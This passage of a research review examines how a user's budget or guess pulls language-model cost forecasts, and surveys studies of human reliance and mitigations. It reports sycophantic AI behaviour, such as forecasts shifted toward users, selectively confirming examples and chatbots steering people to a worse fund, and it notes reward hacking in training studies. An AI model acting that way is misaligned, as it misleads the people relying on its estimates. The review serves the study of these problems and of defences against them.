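In QuantSightBench, newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google generally had better coverage than their predecessors on the same questions, which is the best evidence that over-confidence about amounts has shrunk. Comparing FermiEval's 65% with Gemini 3.1 Pro's 79% would be misleading because the questions and requested confidence levels differed.

It is less clear whether newer models give better probabilities. Li and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 did no better than Sonnet 4.5, even though the newer model's training data may have included the outcomes of 480 of the questions. Claude Opus 4.6 scored slightly worse than Opus 4.1. *ConfidenceBench* also reports that newer models were not always better calibrated.

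Some of the newest models still give ranges that are too narrow. In *CausalDS*, Leban, Saarinen and Sun (2026) had twelve models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, estimate causal effects from tables of artificial data. Every model's 95% ranges contained the true effect less than 95% of the time. About three quarters of the ranges that missed were centered correctly but too narrow. The task was statistical analysis rather than forecasting, so the narrow ranges may be partly due to the models choosing formulas that ignored measurement error.

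During training, developers often reward a model for a correct answer and give it nothing for a wrong one. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) notes that this treats a confident error the same as a cautious guess, so calibration can get worse while accuracy improves. Instruction tuning can have a similar effect. *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts* found that this tuning concentrated older models' probabilities on too few answers.

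Developers can instead reward models for accurate probabilities. *Do Your Own Research* (2026) trained a small open model on about 2,100 forecasting questions and tested it on 265 others. The average gap between stated confidence and actual frequency fell from 18.5 to 12.8 percentage points, lower than for any leading model in the comparison.

Rewarding a model for agreement can worsen its calibration. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested a model that had been rewarded for agreeing with planted wrong answers. After this training, the model's confidence needed more correction than that of the original model or one tuned on neutral material. A model may therefore be both sycophantic and over-confident, although shifting a forecast toward a user's budget and giving too narrow a range are separate problems.

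### What a user's number does to the range

No published study appears to have measured how a user's number changes both a model's stated range for an amount and that range's coverage. The theory doesn't settle whether the number narrows or widens the spread of the model's forecasts. In the earlier example with three possible forecasts, the budget lowered the average but raised the standard deviation slightly, from $4,200 to $4,500. A budget close to the model's most likely forecast would have lowered the standard deviation.

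The closest evidence suggests that models often narrow their ranges when given a number. GPT-4 and Claude 2 did so in the study by Schoenegger and colleagues. GPT-5.4 Mini's T-shirt prices also varied less after McKinsey's suggestion, though the researchers didn't ask it for a range. In both cases the number came from a source that might deserve some trust, so the narrowing may have been reasonable.

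Other experiments are related but don't measure how a user's number changes the range a model states. Atwell and colleagues measured how a user's opinion changes a single probability, not a range. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, include an anchoring question that asks for 90% ranges, but the prompt contains no outside number. Valencia-Clavijo reports 95% intervals after low and high anchors. In one version of his test, Llama 2 7B's interval was 16 points wide after an anchor of 10 and 2.4 points wide after an anchor of 65. But he calculated these intervals from the model's probabilities, so they don't show what range the model would have stated to a user.

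A direct experiment would use renovations whose final bills became known after the models' training data ended. Each model would give a middle estimate and a 90% range for every kitchen, in separate conversations, with one of four additions to the request:

- no number
- a number labelled random
- a budget based only on the user's savings
- a quote from a builder whose typical error the prompt states

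The numbers would be above the baseline for some kitchens and below it for others. Researchers would record how far the middle estimate moved, how much the range's width changed, and how many bills fell above and below each range. If the job is fully described, a random number or a savings-based budget should leave the range unchanged. A $45,000 quote with a $9,000 error should move the range and narrow it, from $22,100–$41,900 to about $27,800–$44,200. A model that narrowed its range by the same amount for a savings-based budget would be treating the budget as evidence.

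Researchers would need about 500 kitchens per group for an 80% chance of detecting a drop in coverage from 90% to 84%, if each group had different kitchens. Using the same kitchens in every group would probably require fewer. Researchers could measure changes in the center and width of the intervals much sooner, because those comparisons don't require the final bills.

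## Studies of people who rely on model estimates

A user who asks a model for a second opinion usually combines the answer with what they already believed. Suppose $20,000 is now the user's guess at what the kitchen will cost, not their spending limit. If the model gives its baseline forecast of $32,000 and the user averages the two, they get $26,000. But if the user mentioned the guess and it pulled the forecast down to $28,400, the average is only $24,200. The user believes both figures counted equally, but their own guess has 65% of the weight, 50% directly and 15% through the model's answer.

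This is circular confirmation. The user's belief shapes the advice, and the advice then seems to support the belief. If the user gives the model's answer a weight of a, and the pull is p, then

total weight of the user's own guess = (1 − a) + a × p

### What the circle costs

The harm from the pull depends on how accurate the user's guess is. Suppose the baseline forecast has a standard deviation of $6,000 and its errors are independent of the guess's. If the guess also has a standard deviation of $6,000, averaging it with the baseline forecast gives a standard deviation of about $4,200. Averaging it with the pulled forecast gives $4,400, which is hardly worse. But if the guess has a standard deviation of $12,000, the pull raises the average's standard deviation from $6,700 to $8,100, and the user would do better to use the baseline forecast alone.

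The false sense of agreement may matter more. At a pull of 1, the model's figure would match the user's and add no information. But the user would assume that each figure had an independent error of $6,000 and conclude that the typical error had dropped to $4,200.

A user can double-count their guess even if the model weighs it correctly. If the guess is $20,000, the model's baseline is $32,000, and the two are equally accurate, the model's best answer is their average, $26,000, and the user should adopt it. A user who averages that answer with the guess again ends up at $23,000.

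Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, work out when this kind of mistake outweighs the value of the advice. In their theory, a person and an AI draw partly on the same evidence, but the person treats the AI's advice as independent. The person still benefits if the overlap is small, but if it is moderate, a weak AI's advice makes decisions worse than no advice would, even though it contains useful information. In the theory, overlap is a fixed feature of a subject such as medical diagnosis, but a user who types a guess into the prompt increases it.

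*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) describes an earlier study by Agarwal and colleagues in which AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and ignored the overlap between the predictions and their own information.

### More confidence without more discovery

Batista and Griffiths (2026) show in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* that circular confirmation can mislead even a person who reasons perfectly from what they see. In their theory, a person forms a hypothesis, tells a chatbot about it and gets an example in return. An unbiased chatbot draws the example from the real world, while a sycophantic one draws it from the world as it would be if the hypothesis were true. The person assumes the example came from the real world and updates their belief using Bayes' rule.

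Suppose, with invented figures, that people see the numbers 2-4-6 and must work out the rule behind them. They think there is a 60% chance that the rule is "even numbers rising by two" and a 40% chance that it is "any three even numbers", which is the true rule. One in ten examples of the true rule rises by two. An example from an unbiased chatbot therefore rules out the narrow rule nine times in ten, and people's average belief in that rule falls from 60% to about 9%.

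Now suppose that 60% of people tell a sycophantic chatbot the narrow rule and 40% tell it the true one. Everyone in the first group gets an example that rises by two, and their belief in the wrong rule goes up to 94%. Most people in the second group see the wrong rule ruled out. Averaged over everyone, belief in the wrong rule is still exactly 60%. Batista and Griffiths prove that this holds in general:

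average belief after the example = belief before the example

People who keep receiving examples that fit one hypothesis grow more certain of it, even without wishful thinking, but as a group they get no closer to the truth.

To test the theory, the researchers had 557 people play a version of this game, which the psychologist Peter Wason devised in 1960. Participants saw 2-4-6, guessed the rule behind it, and rated from 0 to 100 how likely their guess was to be right. The chatbot, based on GPT-5.1, then gave them another example. Each participant played three rounds. The true rule was that all three numbers are even.

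| How the chatbot chose examples | Participants who found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| At random from sets of even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the participant's rule | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To fit the participant's rule | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No instructions about examples | 5.9% | +5.4 |

A fifth chatbot had instructions to praise participants' thinking but none about examples, and 11.8% of its users found the rule.

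The ordinary chatbot had about the same effect as the one instructed to confirm. Its users became slightly more confident, although about 94% of them were wrong. The examples were valid, so the harm came from what the chatbot left out. Similarly, a user who says a kitchen should cost about $20,000 could get a list of real kitchens that cost about that much and none that cost $35,000.

The evidence on confidence is stronger than the evidence on discovery. Discovery did not differ statistically significantly between the confirming and contradicting chatbots, though it did between the ordinary chatbot and the random examples. About 16% of the random group gave no final confidence rating, compared with 2% of the confirming group, which makes the groups harder to compare. The experiment had no group that worked without a chatbot, so it can't show whether using one was worse than working alone.

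### A sycophantic chatbot can still help

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, did include people who had no chatbot, and their results are more reassuring. They gave 1,510 US adults ten decisions each from a set of 30, which included investing money, estimating a tax bill and forecasting a company's earnings. Participants said which way they were leaning, then decided either alone or after talking to a chatbot. The chatbot was sycophantic, in that 62% of the considerations it raised supported the participant's leaning.

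Yet the conversations moved people away from their initial leanings, and the gap between those who leaned in opposite directions was 0.22 standard deviations smaller than among people who decided alone. In tasks with a correct answer, errors fell by 0.12 standard deviations. Conlon and Schwardmann also surveyed 249 researchers, 82% of whom predicted that the chatbot would push people further apart.

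Sycophancy still affected participants, however. A second chatbot was instructed to help them feel confident in their leaning, and 77% of its considerations were supportive. It left the gap between the two sides almost unchanged. It raised people's certainty more than the first chatbot did and reduced their errors less, although the difference in errors was not always significant.

These results fit the kitchen arithmetic, in which the pulled forecast of $28,400 still moves the user's estimate in the right direction, but by $4,200 instead of the $6,000 an independent forecast would have produced. A sycophantic adviser can therefore help the user, but less than an independent one would. The two studies don't contradict each other, because Conlon and Schwardmann compared a chatbot with no chatbot, while Batista and Griffiths compared chatbots with each other.

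Participants told the chatbot which way they leaned but didn't have to name a figure, so the experiment provides little evidence about how a stated number shifts an estimate. The strongest sign that conversations moved people's answers further apart came from the task closest to pricing, in which participants said what they would pay for two bags of coffee. That result just missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.054), and with 30 tasks, chance could easily produce one like it.

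A chatbot can also free people from an anchor. The Behavioural Insights Team (BIT), a British research company, tested this in August 2025 with 3,793 UK and US adults, who worked through several scenarios for *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025). In one, they said whether the number of babies born in the US each day was above or below either 100 or 50,000, which the question described as random. They then estimated the number of births, which is actually about 9,900.

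The higher anchor raised the median estimate by about 24,000 among people without a chatbot (an anchoring index of 0.48), by about 9,600 among people who could choose whether to use one, and by about 2,000 among people who had to message one before answering (an index of 0.04). A chatbot that asked reflective questions instead of giving answers made no significant difference, which suggests that people benefited more from the answer than from extra thought.

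The task was unusually easy for the model. The number of births is a published statistic, and the model was told in its instructions that the anchor was random. Neither would be true of a kitchen estimate. The size of the benefit is also uncertain, because 30% of the people who had to use the chatbot dropped out, compared with 6% of those without one. BIT calculates that, in the worst case, these dropouts could greatly weaken the result or even reverse it.

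### How much weight people give an AI's number

Circular confirmation matters only if people act on the model's answer. Psychologists use the term "weight of advice" for how far a person moves from their first estimate toward the advice. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) cite studies in which people moved about 30% of the way on average, and about 45% when the advice came from an algorithm.

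In one experiment, 28 pathology specialists, most with more than 15 years of experience, estimated the percentage of tumor cells in 20 tissue images, a task from their daily work. Two weeks later they repeated the task with an AI's estimate on the screen. The AI was an image-recognition program, not a language model, and it was substantially wrong on about half of the images. In each round, the specialists had only ten seconds per image for half of the images.

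The researchers fitted a statistical model that predicted each final estimate from the expert's first estimate and the AI's figure.

| Condition | Weight of the expert's first estimate | Weight of the AI's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| All images | 0.55 | 0.44 |
| No time limit | 0.57 | 0.41 |
| Ten seconds | 0.50 | 0.48 |

The AI made the experts more accurate overall. Their average error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without a time limit and from 15.3 to 12.2 with one. But laboratories often need to know only whether tumor cells exceed a threshold, and the AI made those judgments slightly less accurate. Wrong AI advice overturned a correct judgment in 38 of 560 cases (about 7%), while correct advice fixed a wrong judgment in 29. The time limit didn't make the harmful reversals more common, but it made the resulting errors larger.

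With the AI's help, the experts' average confidence also rose from 3.3 to 3.6 out of 5. They relied on the AI more when they felt more confident during the second round. More experienced experts relied on it less.

Some of the 0.44 may not reflect reliance on the AI. The experts examined each image again in the second round, and if this made their estimates more accurate, they would move closer to an accurate AI figure even if they ignored it. A control group that repeated the task without the AI could have separated the two effects. But reliance must explain some of the shift, because the experts also moved toward the AI's figure when it was inaccurate, though less far.

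A homeowner who gave the model's answer a weight of 0.44 would move from $20,000 to about $25,300 after an independent forecast, but only to $23,700 after a forecast pulled toward the $20,000 figure.

People may follow a chatbot's advice even when it clearly costs them money. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, had people choose between two virtual index funds, one of which was better in every respect. The share who chose the better fund rose by more than 20 percentage points when a chatbot promoted it and fell by almost 30 points when the chatbot promoted the worse one. The chatbot was just as persuasive when participants learned that it came from a bank with an interest in their choice. Paid human advisers were significantly less persuasive than the chatbot.

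Other experiments find less influence. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants rated a chatbot's advice as much more convincing than a person's, but neither kind of advice changed what they did when money was at stake. A user's praise for a forecast is therefore poor evidence that they will act on it.

### How confident wording changes reliance

A model can present a forecast that has shifted toward the user's number as confidently as an independent one. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) tested how confident wording affects people's attention to errors. Each of 800 participants read one AI explanation of a moral judgment about an image and a short text. The researchers planted errors in many of the explanations and varied the tone from hedged ("might", "perhaps") to confident ("definitely", "it is evident that").

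Confident wording made participants' odds of reporting an error about 39% lower than a neutral tone did. It had no significant effect on agreement with the judgment or on stated trust. Asking users whether they trust a confident answer may therefore not reveal the main effect, which is that they check it less.

Participants had the most trouble spotting missing steps. They reported an error in 39% of explanations with a missing step, compared with 69% of those with a contradiction and 66% of those with an invented detail. If confident wording reduced the odds of reporting a missing step by the same proportion, the 39% would drop to about 28%. A cost breakdown that leaves out rewiring has this kind of flaw, and so does one that a model has rewritten to justify the user's number.

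An AI's certainty also affects how sure people are of their own decisions. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants rated their confidence at about 5.9 out of 7 when the AI was certain and 5.6 when it was not. Whether the advice was correct made a smaller difference, about 0.14 points. In a randomized experiment in *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026), people's self-confidence followed the AI's stated confidence and stayed high after they stopped using a confident AI. Feedback on their answers reduced the effect but didn't remove it.

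The largest reported effect comes from *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), in which Valerio Capraro, Chiara Marcoccia and colleagues studied the effects of incorrect AI advice. According to The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident*, when people had access to the advice, the share of "I don't know" answers fell from 44% to 3% and accuracy from 27% to 9%, while confidence rose from 30% to 76%. Paying people for correct answers barely helped. These figures show how much wrong advice can mislead people, but they don't measure the effect of a typical mix of good and bad advice.

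*What's the Difference?* (2026), an experiment on self-diagnosis with an AI, cites earlier research in which a partner's agreement raised people's confidence more than disagreement lowered it. If the same is true of cost forecasts, users will trust a model more when it moves its forecast toward their guess, even though this makes the forecast less informative.

Showing the model's uncertainty doesn't reliably solve the problem, and many models also state ranges that are too narrow. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) had 192 people answer eight hard medical questions with the help of an AI that was wrong on four of them. Highlighting the words the model was least certain about made people agree with it more often. A single uncertainty score for the whole answer lowered people's confidence in their own answers but didn't increase agreement. Scores for each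 step of the reasoning also lowered confidence, and led people to check less for themselves. None of the displays reliably improved accuracy.

*Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems*, a review of earlier experiments, concludes that confidence signals help when they match the system's real accuracy and can cause over-reliance when they don't. None of the studies in the review directly compared confidence expressed in words with confidence expressed in numbers, so it is unclear whether "probably around $28,000" would make a user more careful than a stated range.

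### When following the model is sensible

Collins argues that researchers are often wrong to call it anchoring bias when people move toward an AI's number. In one study he criticizes, by Rastogi and colleagues (2022), people predicted whether students would pass a class. The experimenters said that the AI was 85% accurate and chose practice questions on which it was that accurate. They then lowered its accuracy to about 58% in the first test by reversing some of its predictions. Participants who kept following it made more mistakes, but they had good reason to trust it. In a second experiment, people with the AI did better than people without it when it was right and worse when it was wrong.

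Collins thinks the more common mistake is to follow good advice too little. He reanalyzed data from an experiment that let people change ten of an algorithm's forecasts, and found that their changes made the forecasts worse. He also cites Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone's 2024 review of 106 experiments, in which people and AI systems working together usually did worse than the better of the two alone.

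The argument is convincing when the adviser has a good record and knows something the person doesn't. Most homeowners have renovated few kitchens, so a user with only a vague idea of the price should probably move most of the way toward an independent $32,000 forecast. A user who stays near $20,000 is then anchored on their own guess, and following the model's forecast would correct that.

The argument is weaker if the user's guess has already moved the forecast, because part of the advice is then no longer new information. At a pull of 1, the forecast would equal the guess regardless of any information the model had about kitchens, so following it would leave the user's estimate unchanged. The model's record is also less relevant, because a model that forecasts well from a description of the job alone may do worse when the prompt includes a guess. The AI in the student experiment similarly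 did worse than its practice record suggested.

However, a user who suspects flattery and discounts the model's answer ends up even closer to their original guess. If the guess and the baseline are equally accurate, the best estimate is still $26,000. To reach it, the user has to move 71% of the way from $20,000 to the pulled forecast of $28,400, instead of the 50% that would be right for an independent forecast. A user who knew the pull was 0.3 could work out the original $32,000, but they can't determine the pull from a single answer.

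### How many people ask, and what it costs them

Surveys suggest that many people ask chatbots about money but fewer act on the answers. Verasight's *Three-quarters of Americans haven't used AI to manage money or investments* (2026) reports that 25% of 1,000 US adults had used AI for their finances. Nine percent had made a decision about saving, budgeting or spending based on what they learned, which would be more than 20 million people nationwide.

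Gallup polled 5,075 Americans aged 21 or older in March and April 2026 (The Commercial Record, 2026). About one in five of those who had sought financial advice in the past year had turned to AI, and only 3% of adults trusted it "a great deal" on managing money (Morga, 2026). Business use may be more common. Pew Research Center (2026) found that 38% of employed US adults use chatbots for tasks at work, though many of those tasks have nothing to do with costs or prices.

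None of these surveys shows how many people ask for a cost forecast, or how many mention a budget, quote or guess when they do, so the number of people exposed to circular confirmation is unknown.

The losses are also unknown, since no field study appears to have traced a household's or firm's losses to a forecast shifted by its own budget or quoted estimate. In a survey by NerdWallet, a personal finance company, 29% of Americans who had acted on a chatbot's financial advice said it had hurt their finances, while 39% said it had helped. These are people's own impressions, and they don't show what was wrong with the advice.

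A study of people who rely on model estimates would need their original conversations, the amounts they set aside and their final bills. Researchers could rerun each request without the user's number to see how far it had moved the forecast, then check whether the people whose forecasts moved furthest toward a low figure ran short of money most often. They would have to allow for the possibility that people who name low figures also plan badly in other ways.

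## Trials of safeguards

A model that ignored every number in a request would not be swayed by a budget based on the user's savings, but it would also miss any useful information in a careful builder's quote. A good safeguard therefore has to reduce unwarranted influence while still letting the model use relevant evidence, without losing too much accuracy or taking too much computing or user time. Most researchers have measured only the reduction in influence.

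### Telling the model to resist

The easiest safeguard to add is an extra sentence in the prompt. Lou and Sun (2024), in *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models*, tested several such sentences on questions from a game in which people predict events such as share prices and the weather. For 12 of the questions, the prompt included a relevant fact and a high or low prediction attributed to an expert. One question asked for the temperature during a beer festival in Ottawa. The fact was the temperature a week earlier, 68°F, and the prediction was either 60°F or 76°F.

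The researchers ran each version 30 times. Dividing the published differences between answers by the differences between predictions, and averaging over the 12 questions, gives these anchoring indexes:

| Added instruction | GPT-4o | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| Reason step by step | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| State general principles first | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| Ignore the expert's prediction | 0.88 | 0.89 |
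| Reflect on the answer and correct it | 0.80 | 0.87 |

None of the instructions made a noticeable improvement. The index stayed near 0.9 even when the user told the model to ignore the expert's prediction. An expert's prediction may otherwise deserve some weight, but after that instruction the index should be close to 0.

Lou and Sun also showed GPT-4 both predictions at once. On the eight questions where its original answer lay between the two predictions, its new answer was close to the original, such as 68.5°F in Ottawa. On the other four, the answer stayed well away from the original. GPT-4 may have answered near the middle of the two predictions. A $45,000 quote and a $20,000 budget happen to average $32,500, but quotes of $45,000 and $38,000 would average $41,500. To pick a number that balances the first, a user would already need to know the baseline forecast.

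A warning against anchoring can also affect forecasts when the user has given no number. In *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025) tested 38 prompts on 100 ForecastBench questions with four models from 2024. A warning against anchoring changed the average Brier score by 0.001, but it produced forecasts closer to 50% than any other prompt did. An instruction to use Bayesian reasoning made the Brier score significantly worse, by 0.030. The prompts contained no number from a user, so the trial shows the instructions' side effects but not whether they reduce anchoring.

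In *CogBias*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) told three older models to think carefully and rely only on objective facts. This lowered accuracy by 4.4 percentage points on a group of 30 judgment biases that includes anchoring. Changes for individual biases ranged from a gain of 7.7 points to a loss of 21, so the average is weak evidence of the effect on anchoring. Bini and colleagues made several models modestly more rational by telling them to act as a rational investor, but versions of the instruction that added useful information did not reduce bias.

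### More reasoning

In *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, Obada Kraishan tested whether longer reasoning makes models less biased. Seven models answered 30 questions about management decisions, five for each of six biases. Kraishan capped their reasoning at 0, 1,024, 4,096 or 8,192 tokens, but the caps only weakly controlled how much the models reasoned. Claude Haiku 4.5 used an average of 437 tokens under the 1,024-token cap and 620 under the 8,192-token cap. GPT-5.1 used about 117 under all three positive caps, and DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 often exceeded the 1,024-token cap. Kraishan therefore compared bias with the number of tokens each model actually used.

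Anchors moved the models' answers by an average of 16% of the answer scale, and more reasoning did not reliably reduce this or any other bias. Kraishan ran Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.1 each with reasoning on and off, so differences in size or training can't explain the result. However, the test covered only short reasoning in those two models, and only five questions involved anchoring.

Reasoning looked more helpful in SynAnchors and in the bargaining experiments. But Kraishan cites another study in which QwQ and DeepSeek-R1 resisted framing better than other models, though they showed no comparable gain on other biases. These results are mixed, so a user can't count on a reasoning setting to remove the influence of a budget.

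Kraishan also told the models to restate every number in the prompt before answering. Anchoring fell on all five questions, but only by about a tenth on average, and two of the seven models did not improve. The result narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.057). If a budget had pulled the kitchen forecast down by $3,600, this reduction would restore about $330. The instruction is easy to add, and it may be safer than asking for five estimates, which increased anchoring in one of Jhang's models. Kraishan did not test whether restating the numbers also makes a model respond less to a good quote.

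### A warning that only seemed to work

Companies often use language models to rate the work of other models. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, tested whether an earlier rating affects a new one. Eight models rated 20 texts from 0 to 5. In some prompts, the researchers described the text as a revision and included a low, randomly drawn earlier score. Seven of the models then gave lower ratings on average. The drop was 0.41 points for GPT-4.1 and 0.71 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Some of the drop may have come from calling the text a revision.

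The researchers then tried two remedies with GPT-4.1 on one of the texts, a summary.

| Instruction | Rating without an earlier score | Rating with one | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.25 | 3.82 | −0.43 |
| Analyze each criterion separately | 4.46 | 3.83 | −0.63 |
| Disregard the earlier score | 4.50 | 4.04 | −0.46 |

Neither instruction reduced the shift, and the separate analysis made it 48% larger while using 18% more tokens. The warning did stop the new rating from varying with the earlier score, which had otherwise raised it by about 0.27 per point. But every rating given with the warning was still almost half a point too low. An experimenter who compared only high and low scores, as the anchoring index does, would have missed this error and concluded that the warning worked perfectly. A test of any safeguard for budgets therefore needs a version of the request with no number.

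The same warning did work on a different task, in which GPT-4.1 checked whether marketing messages followed the rules. On 219 messages, a wrong label from an earlier check lowered its accuracy from 76.3% to 68.5%. When the warning was added, accuracy was 74.4% whether or not the wrong label was present. The warning may therefore have lowered accuracy by about two points when there was no wrong label. The earlier labels were always wrong, so the experiment can't show whether the warning would also make a model ignore correct ones. Kapetanovic and colleagues conclude that the direct safeguard is to leave irrelevant information out of the prompt.

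### Considering the opposite suggestion

Bhalla and Gligorić (2026), in *SWAY*, had more success with a prompt that makes the model consider the opposite of what the user suggests. They gave six models contested yes/no questions, such as whether video games make children smarter, and added a sentence suggesting that the answer was yes or no. Their score for sycophancy is

score = log₁₀(share of "yes" answers when the user suggests yes ÷ share when the user suggests no)

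A score of 0 means the suggestion has no effect, and a score of 1 means "yes" is ten times as common when the user suggests it.

The remedy first gives the model ten worked examples. The model then identifies what the user is suggesting, considers what the answer would be if the user had suggested the opposite, reasons from general knowledge, answers as if the user had suggested nothing, and gives its final answer. When the user sounded certain, the remedy lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score from 1.40 to 0.02, which means that "yes" went from being 25 times as common after a suggestion of yes to about 5% more common. By contrast, simply telling Llama 4 Scout not to be sycophantic made it more sycophantic.

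Claude Haiku 4.5 already tended to disagree with users, and the longer prompt made it answer "yes" less than half as often when the user was certain of yes as when the user was certain of no. Gemma 3 4B remained somewhat sycophantic. The ordinary prompt limited models to a one-token answer, so some of the improvement may come from the longer prompt letting them write out several steps.

Bhalla and Gligorić checked whether the remedy keeps useful evidence. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 explicit evidence for or against a claim, and its answers still changed in response to it. The result is encouraging, but the test covered only one model and yes/no questions.

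In the kitchen example, a user could ask what the model would forecast with a budget of $50,000 instead of $20,000, and with no budget. Nobody seems to have tested this kind of question with dollar amounts. The second budget might become an anchor too. Extra background facts increased anchoring in SynAnchors, possibly for the same reason.

### Removing the number

With all of these prompts, the model can still read the user's number. In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Christian and Mazor (2026) compared telling a model to ignore information with removing it. They asked GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5 7B to make 65 yes/no decisions about people, such as whether to approve a loan, and varied the person's race and gender. They also removed those details to find each model's "blind" answer.

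The table shows how far GPT-4.1's answers were from its blind ones, in log odds of "yes". A change of 3.85 would raise a 50% chance of "yes" to 98%.

| What GPT-4.1 received | Average distance from its blind answer |
|---|---|
| The full description | 3.85 |
| The same, with an instruction not to discriminate | 4.85 |
| The same, with an instruction to ignore race and gender | 4.64 |
| The same, with an instruction to answer as if it didn't know them | 9.24 |
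| The full description, then a version without race and gender | 7.25 |

The instructions partly reduced the average advantage of one group over another, but they moved individual answers further from the blind answers. Adding a redacted description later in the same conversation also left GPT-4.1 further from its blind answers than no remedy did. A user may therefore be unable to undo the effect of a budget by writing "forget my budget". A safer option is to start a new conversation with any memory of earlier ones turned off.

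The safeguard that worked was showing each model the answer of a blind copy, which is the same model in a new conversation without the biasing details. Both models mostly followed the copy's answer, which brought them closer to their blind answers than any instruction had.

The researchers also tested sycophancy on 60 disputes. Each prompt gave both sides of the story and varied only which side was the user's. GPT-4.1 favored the user on average, but when told not to be sycophantic, it favored the other person. In another version, a copy of the model that wasn't told which person was the user judged the dispute between "Person D" and "Person Q", and GPT-4.1 saw that verdict before answering. GPT-4.1 followed verdicts that supported the user 83% of the time and those that did not 76% of the time. This gap suggests that some sycophancy remained, though much less than with any instruction.

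Christian and Mazor interpret the gap as knowing sycophancy, but their results show only that the user's side still affected the model's answer after the model had seen the blind verdict. A model that consults a blind forecast may still adjust it in the user's favor, so someone asking about a kitchen should see the blind forecast itself on the screen.

A model also can't be relied on to consult a blind copy of itself unprompted. When GPT-4.1 had a tool for doing this and was told to ignore race and gender, it used the tool in only 24% of cases. In a third of those, its question still contained gendered pronouns. Similarly, a request for a cost forecast can still hint at the budget if the user deletes "$20,000" but leaves in "affordable". Consulting a blind copy also requires at least one more call to the model, which adds some delay and expense.

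### A two-step forecast for the kitchen

A user can apply the same idea without special tools:

1. Start a new conversation, describe the kitchen fully, leave out every budget and quote, and ask for a forecast with a 90% range. Save the answer.
2. Reveal the number and where it came from. For a quote, say whether the builder saw the kitchen and how close his earlier quotes were to the final bills. Ask for a second forecast next to the first, and for the reason for any change.

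The table shows what a well-calibrated model should answer with the figures used so far.

| | $20,000 budget based on savings | $45,000 quote with a typical error of $9,000 |
|---|---|---|
| First forecast | $32,000 | $32,000 |
| Second forecast | $32,000 | $36,000 |
| Second 90% range | $22,100 to $41,900 | $27,800 to $44,200 |
| Good reason | The budget says nothing about the cost | The builder saw the kitchen and has a known record |

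If the forecast drops from $32,000 to $28,400 after the user reveals the budget, the user can ask what fact about the kitchen explains the difference. The reply "At that price I assumed stock cabinets" might supply one, and the user can then say which cabinets they want. A reply that the lower figure better reflects the budget gives no fact about the kitchen.

A user can check a quote further by separating the builder's facts from his price. If he charged more because of old wiring, the user can open another new conversation and add the wiring to the description without mentioning $45,000. If the model's estimate rose from $32,000 to $35,000, the increase would reflect the wiring alone. This won't capture everything an experienced builder noticed, but it shows how much of the gap between the estimate and the quote the model can explain without seeing his price.

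The first forecast is the most dependable part of the procedure because the model makes it before the user supplies a number. The second is less dependable because the model may adopt that number, as Claude Haiku 4.5 usually did with plausible T-shirt prices. A second forecast that exactly matches the quote shouldn't replace the first without a good reason. Users who know roughly how accurate the builder is can instead use the weighting formula to combine the first forecast and the quote.

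Researchers have tested parts of this procedure, but apparently no one has tested all of it on costs or prices. Christian and Mazor used the reverse order, showing the model the biasing details before the blind answer. A direct trial would use finished renovations to compare the errors of the first forecast, the second forecast and a forecast from a single ordinary request.

### Training and steering

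Developers can also train a model to give the same answer whether or not the prompt reveals the user's view. *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* (2024) describes an early version, which trains the model on its own answers to prompts that leave out the user's view. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) compares this with a version that matches the model's internal activations instead of its written answers, and reports that both reduced sycophancy equally well. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) applies a related method to multiple-choice questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer.

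Training a model to resist a user's opinions may not stop other irrelevant details, such as a budget, from shifting its forecast. In the 2024 experiments, this training did not make GPT-3.5's answers more consistent when the researchers reworded the question.

*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) reports that consistency training methods that reliably reduced reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) also consistently increased sycophancy. The proposed explanation is that agreeing with the user is a coherent strategy that works across many prompts, while reward hacking depends on the details of each task. These results may conflict with those of the other studies because the methods train the model to match different things. Training a model to match the answer it gives without the user's view should reduce sycophancy, whereas rewarding it for agreeing with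 itself can strengthen whatever it already does most often.

The choice of training examples also determines whether the model still uses good evidence. *Position* (2026), which argues for making models more self-consistent, defines a suitable pair as two prompts that mean the same thing but reveal different preferences. Two requests that ask only for the cost of a fully described kitchen fit this definition if they differ only in that one mentions a budget based on the user's savings. They don't fit if one includes a builder's quote, because the quote adds information about the cost. Training the model to ignore both budgets and quotes would reduce sycophancy but make its forecasts worse. Shapira and colleagues' findings suggest this risk is real, since they found that yielding to users and responding to reliable sources depend partly on the same parameters.

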